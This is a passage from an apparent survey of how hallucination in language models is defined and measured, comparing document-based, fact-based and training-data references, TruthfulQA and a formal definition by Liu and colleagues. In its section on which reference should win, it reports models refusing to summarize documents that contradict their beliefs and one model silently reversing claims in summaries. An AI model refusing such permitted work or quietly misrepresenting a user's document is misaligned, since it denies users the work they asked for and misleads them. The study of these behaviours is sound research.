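A correct document helped both models, and an incorrect one hurt them, especially GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the documents also affected the results, although it doesn't indicate which document is correct. The scores without documents are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "no" would be right in 73.5% of the cases.

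The third row depends heavily on the choice of reference. Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to answer "based on the given contextual knowledge" but scored the answers against the evidence. A model that used the incorrect document every time would have followed the instruction and scored zero. GPT-4o's 64.5% is roughly how often it disregarded its document, which would count as failure in an evaluation of faithfulness to the document.

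Chen, Qian and colleagues found an even larger effect when they inserted common misconceptions into the context. In this test, which they describe as a worst case, accuracy with an ordinary prompt was 15.0%. In a broader test, they altered the documents for 2,250 questions, for instance by swapping names or changing dates. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored higher with the altered documents (63.0%) than with none (44.7%).

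An instruction to override the context when it conflicted with established facts raised the score to 73.5%. A longer procedure raised it to 78.1%. In that procedure, the model had to write down the answer the context implied and its own answer, compare them, find the premise behind any conflict and then decide. The gain over the shorter instruction was clear only for swapped names and logical contradictions. Gemini had also generated the altered text, which could have affected its scores.

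*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) examined how instructions affect whether a model relies on a document or on its parametric knowledge. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a language model wrote a true passage, a false one and one without the answer. One false passage named Julian Castro as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary in December 2020. The "Baseline" prompt told models to use both sources and, if they conflicted, to give the answer they believed. The "Verify" prompt told them to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, base the answer mainly on it, and abstain if it was unreliable.

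The results below are percentages for events that took place before the models' training data ended.

| Model | False answer adopted, Baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Correct with a true passage, Baseline | Correct with a true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |

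Asking for a check made the models accept more false answers and give fewer correct ones. With true passages, o4-mini and GPT-5.1 lost correct answers mostly by abstaining. False answers probably rose because the prompt also told the models to base their answers mainly on the passage. On 902 questions about more recent events, Lai and Huang tried a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check. All five models tested adopted the false answer 96.7–97.5% of the time, more than under either of the other prompts.

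A prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge had the opposite effect. For the older events, it restored 82.5–98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, depending on the model, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point. This prompt works only if the model knows the answer. Without a passage, models could answer only 1.3–10.0% of the questions about events after their training data ended. On the 902 most recent questions, o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers despite the warning. A model that has never encountered an event has little reason to reject a plausible report of it, so these scores reflect the quality of the passage as much as the model's judgment.

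The study is limited because all six models date from 2025 or earlier, the passages are artificial and cite no source, and the model that wrote them also graded the answers. Lai and Huang also keep the true answer as the reference even when the prompt gives the passage priority. FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2025, instead has a task that rewards models for following a passage that contradicts world knowledge, so the same answer could pass one benchmark and fail the other.

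### Which reference should win

Using the documents as the reference is practical because a reader can open them and check the answer. Checking the facts requires a further search, which can go badly wrong, as GPT-4o's unreliable "false" labels show. But comparing an answer with a document can also be hard. Adlakha and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on 86.3% of the judgments about support and 92.4% of those about correctness. Judging correctness was simpler because annotators had two options instead of three and were given a gold answer.

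People often supply documents because they want an answer based on them. An accountant who uploads an invoice from 2015 and asks for the tax rate wants the rate on the invoice, even if the state has since changed it. *MAM-AI* (2026), a medical question answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, has to keep to clinical guidelines. Its evaluation counts any clinical claim as unfaithful if the guideline passages do not support it, because a claim added from the model's memory could give a wrong dose.

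Models do not always follow such a request. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the main claim agreed with models' beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of the documents that agreed but only 66.7% of those that did not. On safety-related topics, its main failure was to refuse, which it did 46.6% of the time. Users can see a refusal, but one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of its summaries on those topics. The task was summarization, where the document is the natural reference, but the same behavior would be a serious fault in a system that answers questions about a user's own files.

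The argument for judging answers against the facts is that an answer can faithfully repeat a document's error and still mislead the user. This applies most clearly when the system chose the documents itself. Someone who asks a search engine whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis wants to know whether it does, not what a particular web page claims, and may never open the page. If the answer repeats the myth from the page and is counted as free of hallucination, the system keeps its score while the user is misinformed. A strict faithfulness rule also penalizes a model for correcting the page.

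Some factual questions have no single agreed answer. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 1,094 questions on which sources they verified give incompatible accounts. One source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910 and another as August 27. She was born on the 26th and baptized the next day, which probably explains the difference, but many such disagreements have no easy explanation. The best of 32 models, answering without documents, gave every verified account for only 52.4% of the questions. On nearly all the rest, it gave one account and left out another. Pan and colleagues count such an answer as incomplete, whereas a grader with a single gold answer would mark it right or wrong depending on which account the dataset used.

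The right reference depends on what the user asked for, so an evaluator has to choose it before grading. Liu and colleagues include the rule for resolving such conflicts in their proposed definition of hallucination. A system can also avoid some conflicts by naming its sources. Zahraei and colleagues accept a summary that reports a disputed claim accurately and adds a separate disclaimer. Similarly, an answer to the tax question could say that a page about Modesto gives California's average as 8% and that the state's own site gives the statewide rate as 7.25%, since both statements are true and supported by a document.

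## Real-world facts or training data as the reference

A closed-book answer comes with no source document for an evaluator to check it against. Some researchers compare such answers with real-world facts. Others argue that a model can only hallucinate relative to text it has had access to, which here means its training data. The choice matters most when an answer repeats a mistake from the training data, because only researchers who use real-world facts as the reference would call it a hallucination.

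### Checking answers against the facts

In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguish factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's input or contradicts another part of the same answer. They replaced the intrinsic and extrinsic types with these two because people now use language models for open-ended requests, where most hallucinations are factual errors.

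Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, have three categories, which cover much the same ground.

| Problem with the answer | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | Factuality: factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting |
| Cannot be verified | Factuality: factual fabrication | Fact-conflicting |
| Ignores the user's instruction | Faithfulness: instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting |
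| Departs from a supplied document | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Input-conflicting |
| Contradicts itself | Faithfulness: logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting |

The word "context" can be misleading here because Huang and colleagues use it to mean the supplied document, while Zhang and colleagues use it to mean what the model has already written.

Zhang and colleagues' example of a fact-conflicting hallucination is an answer naming Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. Urraca was his wife, and his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. Huang and colleagues illustrate fabrication with an answer that says building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". There is no evidence that such an animal existed, and since no wild tigers lived in nineteenth-century France, the claim is better described as false than as unverifiable. Contradiction and fabrication are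 therefore as hard to tell apart as intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations are when the world is the reference.

Both taxonomies are broad. Huang and colleagues count it as a hallucination when a model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish replies that the capital is Paris. The model has failed to follow the instruction, but it has not made anything up. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting in order to have a clear standard. They acknowledge that this would include a sensible idea for a research paper, and that other researchers disagree.

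They also accept that no authoritative source of world knowledge exists and that choosing a suitable one for a particular question can be hard. They regard this as a practical difficulty and still use world knowledge as the reference.

Ji and colleagues moved in the same direction when they added a section on large language models to their survey in January 2024. The new section extends hallucination to include "deviations from world knowledge" and describes hallucination in these models as mostly extrinsic. But they left section 2.2 unchanged, so the survey still states that GQA research focuses on intrinsic hallucination, with world knowledge as the source. A false closed-book answer is therefore intrinsic according to section 2.2 and probably extrinsic according to the new section. The two sections are consistent only if "source" means world knowledge in section 2.2 and the model's input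 in the new section, since a question with no accompanying document contains little that an answer could contradict.

### The argument for using the training data

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that Huang's and Zhang's groups confuse hallucination with factuality. *HalluLens* is mainly a benchmark, but it begins with an argument about definitions that can be set out in four steps:

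1. Hallucination is a conflict between what a model writes and some source.
2. The source must be something the model had access to, either in training or in its input.
3. A closed-book question comes with no document, so the relevant source is the training data.
4. The training data can differ from the facts, for instance because the world has changed since training ended.

A false closed-book answer is therefore not a hallucination if it agrees with the training data. Bang and colleagues treat it as a failure of factuality, which they consider a separate problem. They keep the survey's two labels but redefine them. An *extrinsic* hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. An *intrinsic* hallucination either contradicts the input or lacks support from it.

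Their main example is a model whose training data ends in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. Paris hosted the Games in the summer of 2024, so this answer was wrong by that December, but it was not a hallucination because it agreed with the training data. If a model answers that the latest Games took place in Cape Town, which has never hosted them, the answer is an extrinsic hallucination.

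In another example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Bang and colleagues call this an extrinsic hallucination because a nonexistent bookstore would be absent from the training data. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document.

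Bang and colleagues also give practical reasons for separating hallucination from factuality. A model can hallucinate less by declining to answer when it is unsure, but it will still lack facts such as who hosted the last Olympics, which search results can supply. They add that facts can be disputed, whereas a test for hallucination can be defined "internally with respect to the model".

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) adopts a similar definition of extrinsic hallucination and argues that the split between faithfulness and factuality confuses the cause of an error with the standard for judging it. In its example, a document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and a model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the document. The example is a weak argument against the older terms, because "faithfulness" and "factuality" already describe it accurately without referring to what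 caused the answer.

The second step in Bang and colleagues' argument is the most disputable. Ji and colleagues originally defined hallucination by the source content *provided* to the model. Huang's and Zhang's groups extended that definition to real-world facts, and Bang's group extended it to the training data. Bang's version is closer to the original, since a model cannot misrepresent an event that nothing in its training or input described. This is a good reason not to blame an outdated answer on the model's recall, but a weaker reason to stop using the word "hallucination", which other researchers apply to the effect on the reader.

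The training-data definition does handle one case that is difficult for competing definitions. A model might claim that 4,212 people crossed the Kestrel Bridge on its opening day, when nobody counted them. The training data presumably contains no such figure, so the answer has no basis in it and is an extrinsic hallucination.

This result follows only if "inconsistent with the training data" means "unsupported by the training data". If the data contains nothing about Storyhouse, it cannot contradict a description of the shop. Claims that follow from the data must also count as supported, even if the data doesn't state them. Otherwise a model that correctly multiplied two large numbers would be hallucinating whenever no training document contained the product.

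### Checking answers against data that nobody can see

The developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so an outside evaluator usually cannot check whether a claim was in it. In the limitations section of the ACL version of *HalluLens*, Bang and colleagues mention the benchmark's emphasis on extrinsic hallucination and its restriction to English, but not this problem.

In their benchmark, Bang and colleagues assume that the training data of most advanced models includes Wikipedia, and they write questions from its pages. They also ask about invented things, such as Storyhouse, to test how models respond when their training data doesn't cover something. Developers who know what their model was trained on can replace the benchmark's September 2023 copy of Wikipedia with one that matches their training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence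 in LLMs?* defends the assumption about Wikipedia as a "documented approximation", which is better than leaving it unstated.

The assumption is plausible. If Wikipedia is in the training data, finding a claim there shows that the claim has support, but failing to find it shows very little, because the training data also includes a great deal of other text. Annotators who examined 500 claims from the models' longer answers could not verify about 5% of them in Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues count unverifiable claims as hallucinations, while acknowledging that Wikipedia does not cover all of the training data. Some of those claims may have come from a book or news site that the model was trained on.

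Invented names raise a similar problem. Bang and colleagues search the web to confirm that nothing real has the invented name, then infer that the training data contains nothing about it. They also explain the Cape Town error by noting that the city never hosted the Games. In both cases, they use facts about the world as a stand-in for the training data.

In practice, both approaches often rely on Wikipedia. Min and colleagues used it for FActScore because it was a convenient source of facts, and Bang and colleagues use it because models have probably been trained on it. Bang and colleagues accept that SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues designed to measure factuality, could also serve as a rough test of extrinsic hallucination. Most of its questions draw on Wikipedia, and it ranks models in a similar order to Bang and colleagues' own short-answer test. They rule out benchmarks that depend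 on current news or web searches, because a model may have had no chance to learn the answers.

### When the training data is wrong or contradictory

Bang and colleagues do not count an answer as a hallucination if *any part* of the training data supports it, even if other parts contradict it. This gives them a reply to van Deemter's objection that training data would contradict itself. An answer could still be a hallucination if conflicting documents led the model to produce a mixture that none of them supports.

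This rule gives sensible results when reliable sources disagree. If the training data contains two dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, a model can give either one without hallucinating. But the rule does not distinguish between good and bad sources. A single page claiming that the US government carried out the September 11 attacks would be enough to support the claim, however many pages refuted it.

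Fiction also complicates using training data as the reference. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, it answered that they follow the Three Laws of Robotics. Those laws come from Isaac Asimov's stories, which were probably in the training data, along with many discussions of them. A story about robots does not seem to support a claim about real AI systems, so an evaluator who finds matching text also has to interpret what each document claims about the world.

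The preprint and the ACL version of *HalluLens* differ slightly on which false answers the definition exempts. In the preprint, Bang and colleagues write that an answer consistent with the training data should not count as a hallucination if it is wrong "because e.g. the world has changed in the meantime". The ACL version omits this reason and exempts any inaccurate answer that is consistent with the training data. This would include the outdated number of Cracker Barrel restaurants that Xu and colleagues' model gave, which was in its training set, as well as a medical myth that was already false when someone first wrote it down.

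Bang and colleagues do not consider such answers acceptable, and they want developers to measure and fix them as factuality problems. The objection that Bang and colleagues excuse falsehoods is therefore partly a dispute about labels, but the label still has consequences. If a false web page were added to the training data, the same answer could stop counting as a hallucination. A company that reported only its hallucination rate would then appear to have improved its model by training it on misinformation.

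*HALoGEN* (2025) offers a compromise. It splits about 150,000 outputs from 14 language models into atomic claims and checks them against knowledge sources. It then classifies the errors by their likely origin:

- **Type A:** the model incorrectly recalled something in its training data.
- **Type B:** the training data itself was wrong.
- **Type C:** the model fabricated the claim.

All three types count as hallucinations, whereas Type B would not under Bang and colleagues' definition. The facts determine whether there is an error, and the training data helps to explain it. This gives developers the information that Bang and colleagues want them to have, and an error still counts as an error when it matches a false page in the training data. However, outsiders may struggle to tell the three types apart without access to the training data.

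### TruthfulQA and imitated falsehoods

TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, is the hardest case for anyone who uses the training data as the reference. The researchers wrote the questions to draw out *imitative falsehoods*, which they define as false answers that are likely under the model's training distribution. They contrast these with ordinary failures to learn, such as when GPT-3 answered that 1241 × 123 is 14,812 instead of 152,643, a mistake that nothing in its training rewarded.

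They wrote the questions in two stages. They first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest version of GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

In 2021, the best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access and answered a sample of 250 of them. "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

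The best-known finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. Lin and colleagues illustrate the trend with the question of what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 model generated the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror", while the largest generated the answer that you will have seven years of bad luck.

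A larger model might do worse because it has learned more human misconceptions, or because something else about the questions confuses it. To distinguish these explanations, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions, which suggests that the wording was not the main problem. Paraphrasing the original questions also made little difference. These results are good indirect evidence that the models were imitating human misconceptions, although the researchers did not trace the false answers to particular training documents.

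The finding on size is now out of date. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, posted by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that scores seemed to improve with size even for base models, which have had no further training to make them helpful or truthful. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the benchmark with two answer choices.

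Researchers disagree about whether the bad-luck answer is a hallucination. It contradicts the facts, so Huang and colleagues would call it a factuality hallucination, and Zhang and colleagues would call it a fact-conflicting one. In their 2024 additions, Ji and colleagues call TruthfulQA the most representative benchmark of questions likely to cause hallucinations. Bang and colleagues argue that TruthfulQA measures factuality rather than hallucination, because the false answers come from human falsehoods in the training data and the correct answers to some of its questions change over time.

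Their view had a precedent in the WebGPT study, where Nakano and colleagues classed most hallucinations as non-imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that the training objective does not reward. But this is different from asking whether a training document supports the answer, because a model can be likely to produce a false sentence that no document contains and unlikely to repeat a claim that appears in one.

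When asked for a reasonable defense against a suspected vampire, GPT-3 advised inviting the vampire into the house and then staking it. Invitations and stakes are both common in vampire stories, but there may be no story that recommends this plan. If none does, GPT-3 fabricated the advice by combining familiar elements. Lin and colleagues also thought that some questions in their benchmark probably exploited weaknesses other than imitation of the training data. An evaluator who follows Bang and colleagues' definition therefore cannot exclude the whole benchmark on principle, and would have to check whether each false answer came from the training data.

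### Bang and colleagues' re-analysis of TruthfulQA

Bang and colleagues also criticize TruthfulQA as a test of factuality. They call it saturated because its questions have entered training data, so a model could score well by remembering the published answers. They cite earlier work that found contamination likely, but do not measure how much it raised scores.

Bang and colleagues then examined the answers of Llama 3.1 405B on MC1, a common multiple-choice version of the benchmark. In MC1, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed answer, and the model passes if the most probable one is correct. They separately let the model answer in its own words. They concluded that the model could have been factually correct on more than 200 of the questions MC1 had marked wrong, about a quarter of the benchmark.

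A model can write its own correct answer but assign the highest probability to an incorrect option, perhaps because that option is closer to its usual style. The figure therefore mainly measures a mismatch between two ways of testing a model, and does not mean that 200 of the gold answers are wrong. "Could have been" is also a cautious phrase, and Bang and colleagues do not break the total down by cause. Lin and colleagues' own checks suggested that outsiders would disagree with about 6–7% of their reference answers.

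Some of the examples have doubtful gold answers. One is that recreational cannabis use is illegal in every Asian country, but Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out. The question is also only about where "weed" is legal, which could include medical use. Another gold answer is that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial for children's development, but some studies suggest otherwise.

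In other cases the gold answer is defensible but too narrow. TruthfulQA's gold answer to what "WIKI" stands for is that it doesn't stand for anything. Llama's answer was that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". When the question is who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", the gold answer is that nobody knows. Llama's answer was that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud without solid evidence. Both of Llama's answers are accurate and arguably more helpful than the gold answers.

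Another weakness of the multiple-choice format is that a simple decision tree could theoretically reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions, as *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed. The benchmark's creators responded with the two-choice version and found that models performed similarly on both, so this trick probably did not inflate past scores much. But *Judging by the Cover* reports that a basic statistical model can still separate true from false answers in the new version using six surface features, such as length and the number of negations.

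These criticisms weaken TruthfulQA as a measure of factuality, but even if every gold answer were perfect, it would still be unclear whether an imitated falsehood is a hallucination.

### How "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" changed places

Yejin Bang, Ziwei Ji and Pascale Fung worked on both the 2022 survey and *HalluLens*. *HalluLens* presents its categories as consistent with the survey's, but the same answer can receive opposite labels under the two.

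The survey classifies the claim that the Dow Jones tracks 30 stock indexes as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts Wikipedia. If a model gave that answer closed-book, *HalluLens* would classify it as extrinsic, provided the training data did not support it, because there would be no document for it to contradict. If a web page in the training data had made the same mistake, *HalluLens* would not count the answer as a hallucination.

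The survey's other example can change in the opposite direction, from extrinsic to intrinsic. The answer defined a Sadducee as a deceitful person, and Ji and colleagues called it extrinsic because they could not verify it from the source documents. If the model had received those documents as input, *HalluLens* would classify the answer as intrinsic, because its definition of intrinsic hallucination includes content that the input does not support.

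The table compares the two sets of definitions. For closed-book answers, it follows the survey's statement that the source in GQA is world knowledge.

| Answer | 2022 survey | *HalluLens* |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a supplied document | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Adds a detail that is in the training data but not in the supplied document | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Closed-book, false and unsupported by the training data | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
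| Closed-book and false, but supported by the training data | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |

The two works differ even more sharply on memorized text. In the survey's introduction, Ji and colleagues count it as hallucination when a model reveals private details from its training data, such as a person's email address, because the details are not in the model's input. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a closed-book answer that reproduces its training data exactly is the clearest example of an answer without hallucination, though it may still be a serious breach of privacy.

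Both meanings remain in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey published several months after *HalluLens*, still defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucinations as inconsistent with the training data, but illustrates them with the 2022 survey's sentence about COVID-19 vaccine trials in China. That sentence is true, and training data that includes news from after March 2020 probably contains reports of those trials, in which case the example does not fit the definition.

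## Proposals for a common definition

The dispute over "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" is part of a wider disagreement about what "hallucination" means. Two literature reviews have documented this disagreement, and Liu and colleagues have proposed a single definition meant to cover all the others.

### How much usage varies

In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. They retrieved 3,753 records, of which 333 defined the term "hallucination", either directly or by citing another paper. They found no consistent definition and little agreement about what characterizes a hallucination.

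Only seven of these papers concern question answering, and even these use different definitions of hallucination. One defines it as content inconsistent with a source document, another as the tendency of language models to generate false statements, and another as confident answers containing false information that the training data does not support. The reference is a document in the first definition, the facts in the second, and both the facts and the training data in the third. The sorting of papers by task is rough, because the document-based definition comes from Durmus and colleagues, who were using questions to check summaries.

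In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined what researchers asked human judges to do. They screened 12,418 papers published from 2019 to 2024 in leading language-technology conferences and journals, and selected 61 that contained 64 human evaluations of hallucination. Most compared the output with the model's input. Only seven papers used external knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the judges had checked the text against. Under one definition, judges were to give a text the worse score "even if there is one stuff that is not correct" and to give gibberish the same score.

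Six of the 64 evaluations covered question answering, and the references they used varied more than in any other task. This fits poorly with the 2022 survey, which states that GQA research mostly uses world knowledge as the reference. But six evaluations is a very small sample, and most of the reviewed papers appeared after the survey.

Automatic labels vary too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compares the labeling rules in five recent papers on detecting hallucinated answers. Some researchers accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score against the gold answer was at least 0.5, while others accepted anything above 0.3. An answer that scored 0.4 could count as a hallucination in one paper and as correct in another. One group asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same thing as the gold answer.

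### Changing the name

Some writers prefer a different word to "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues cite an objection from psychiatry that language models have no senses with which to hallucinate, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of schizophrenia. They list alternatives including "confabulation", "delusion", "fabrication" and "stochastic parroting". They favor terms such as "fabrication" because "confabulation" and "delusion" are also connected with mental illness.

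The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nevertheless chose "confabulation" for its 2024 risk profile of generative AI. NIST uses the word for false content that a system presents confidently, and for output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements. The term thus covers both factuality and faithfulness, much as "hallucination" does in the taxonomy of Huang and colleagues. A judge still has to decide what to check an answer against, whichever word is used.

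### Liu and colleagues' definition, step by step

Liu and colleagues keep the word and define it as "inaccurate (internal) world modeling" that a user can observe in the output. They first posted their paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. An evaluator who follows it has five things to do:

1. Choose a reference world W. Formally, W consists of possible states of the world (S), possible histories of the interaction, such as instructions and earlier messages (H), and rules about which states and histories can occur together (R). In practice it may be a document, a database, a game or a body of facts.
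2. Specify the view V(W, x), which is the part of that world the model can observe when it receives the input x.
3. Set a conflict policy P, a rule for which source wins when sources disagree.
4. Split the answer y into atomic claims. C(y) is the set of these claims.
5. Apply a truth function T to each claim c. Given W, P and x, it returns *true*, *false* or *unknown*.

The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

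y hallucinates ⇔ T(x, c) = false for some c in C(y)

A benchmark with fixed gold answers is a special case in which the truth function only checks whether the answer matches. Liu and colleagues want a more general structure because the truth of some claims depends on what has already happened. For example, whether a game-playing agent can see an object may depend on whether it picked up a lamp earlier.

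The information available to the model does not directly affect whether a claim counts as a hallucination. A false claim counts even if the model had no access to the relevant fact. Knowing what information was available helps a developer explain the error, because it shows whether the model misread the information or never received it.

Longer answers are more likely to count as hallucinated, since one false claim is enough. If every claim had an independent 2% chance of being false, an answer with five claims would contain a hallucination about 10% of the time, and one with 50 claims about 64% of the time. An evaluator comparing two systems therefore needs to know how long their answers are.

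### The Nobel Prize and Sherlock Holmes

In Liu and colleagues' example of open question answering, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The model answers that Haruki Murakami won it "for his masterful novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism". The reference world is the set of relevant facts from authoritative sources, including the official list of winners. The view is empty because the model receives only the question. Under the conflict policy, facts override the model's memory.

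Liu and colleagues extract two claims from an answer. The first, "Haruki Murakami won the 2023 prize", is false because Jon Fosse won it. This makes the answer a hallucination, even though the second claim, "Murakami writes novels exploring themes of alienation and surrealism", is true.

The example also shows why the answer must be split carefully. The model gave a reason for the award, but neither extracted claim includes it. This makes no difference here, but suppose a model answered that Fosse won the prize for *Septology*, one of his novels. That would be false, since the Swedish Academy honored his plays and prose in general. A careless split would miss the error by extracting only "Fosse won" and "Fosse wrote *Septology*", which are both true. Liu and colleagues leave the method of splitting to whoever designs the evaluation.

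The paper does not formally analyze the Sherlock Holmes example, in which a model ignores the address in its passage and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. If the passage is the reference world and overrides everything else, the truth of "Holmes is fictional" is unknown, because the passage doesn't mention it. If the passage also counts as a description of real life, "Holmes has no real address" is false, so the reply is a hallucination.

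If the reference is the real world, both claims are true and there is no hallucination. The reply may still be unhelpful to someone who wanted the address in the stories, because it does not answer their question. The definition makes the disagreement between the two judges easy to locate but does not settle which of them is right.

### Five answers under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to examples from earlier sections and to the reply about Holmes. It assumes that the first four answers are closed-book and that the training data supports only the one about the Olympics, which was correct when that data ended. The survey gives labels for the Dow Jones and Sadducee answers, based on Wikipedia. Its labels for the Olympics and Storyhouse answers are inferred from its statement that the source is world knowledge. The last column uses the facts as the reference world.

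| Answer | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Dow Jones tracks 30 stock indexes | Intrinsic | Factuality | Extrinsic | Hallucination |
| A Sadducee is a deceitful person | Extrinsic | Factuality | Extrinsic | Hallucination |
| The latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo (judged in December 2024) | Intrinsic | Factuality | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
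| Storyhouse, an invented bookstore, has a unique collection of novels | Intrinsic or extrinsic | Factuality | Extrinsic | Hallucination, if the reference shows that the store does not exist |
| Sherlock Holmes has no real address (the passage gives one) | Intrinsic | Faithfulness | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |

The Dow Jones and Sadducee answers are hallucinations under all four definitions, so the different labels matter less for counting total hallucinations than for comparing rates of "extrinsic" hallucination between two papers.

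The definitions give different verdicts on the Olympics answer because Bang and colleagues use the training data as the reference. An evaluator could reach Bang and colleagues' verdict within Liu and colleagues' framework by choosing a reference world dated September 2023. That would be an odd choice when the user asked in December 2024, since "latest" refers to the time of the question.

An incomplete reference can cause a test to miss a hallucination, as with Storyhouse. A full register of Hong Kong businesses would show that the store does not exist, but its absence from Wikipedia does not, because Wikipedia omits most real bookstores too. With Wikipedia as the reference world, the claim is unknown, so Liu and colleagues' test does not count it as a hallucination, even though the model invented the shop and described its stock.

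The last row depends on the conflict policy. If the passage overrides the facts, Liu and colleagues' verdict changes and all four definitions give the same verdict. That policy is reasonable if the user asked what the passage says, but the question was only where Holmes lives.

### What the definition leaves out

Liu and colleagues write that their definition subsumes earlier ones, which is true for intrinsic hallucinations but doubtful for extrinsic ones. Under their definition, a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts is unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. The summary sentence about Chinese vaccine trials, a standard example of an extrinsic hallucination, would therefore not be a hallucination.

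An evaluator can avoid this problem by adding a rule that the source is complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. Liu and colleagues do this in their summarization example, treating a news article as a "complete and authoritative" account. But any addition to the source then counts as a contradiction of it.

Hedged claims are another gap in Liu and colleagues' framework, which covers "X is true" but not "X is likely true" unless the model gives something testable, such as a 70% probability. A model could therefore avoid being counted as hallucinating by putting "probably" in front of every guess. Even a stated probability is hard to test on one question, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hedged claims may need separate rules.

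The largest gap in Liu and colleagues' framework is the choice of reference. They acknowledge that evaluators of open questions have to use an incomplete source and that conflict policies can be subjective. The framework requires evaluators to disclose these choices but provides no grounds for rejecting a bad one. A company could test its chatbot against its own outdated product database, disclose this, and still satisfy the definition.

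An older formal definition avoids the problem by assuming that every question has exactly one correct output. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* takes it from *Hallucination is Inevitable*. The reference is a function f that gives the correct output for every input. A model hallucinates if, however many examples it has been trained on, its output still differs from f's on at least one input.

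The argument that this is inevitable runs as follows. Let h[i] be the model after training on i examples, and let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be a list of all inputs. For each i, choose f(sᵢ) to differ from the outputs of h[0], h[1], …, h[i] on sᵢ. Then h[j] is wrong on sᵢ whenever i ≥ j, so every version of the model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof chooses the reference specifically so that the model fails, so the result does not imply that a model must get the Nobel question wrong. Taken literally, the definition would also count a correct answer in different words as a hallucination, since f allows only one output. Liu and colleagues' version suits question answering better because it applies to claims and allows for those whose truth is unknown.

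### False beliefs and false statements

Liu and colleagues explain their definition in terms of a model's beliefs, describing hallucinations as errors that "correspond to incorrect beliefs about the reference world". They exclude poor planning and cases where training or prompting has led a model to sound confident although it "may know it is uncertain".

Their formal test makes no such exception, because it depends only on the claims in the output. Suppose a model picks at random between Fosse and Murakami. It has hallucinated only if it names Murakami, although its internal state is the same whichever name it picks. A deliberate lie would also count as a hallucination.

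Elsewhere in the paper, Liu and colleagues accept that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements, and that a model with a poor one could avoid hallucinating by abstaining. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that hallucinations are errors of belief.

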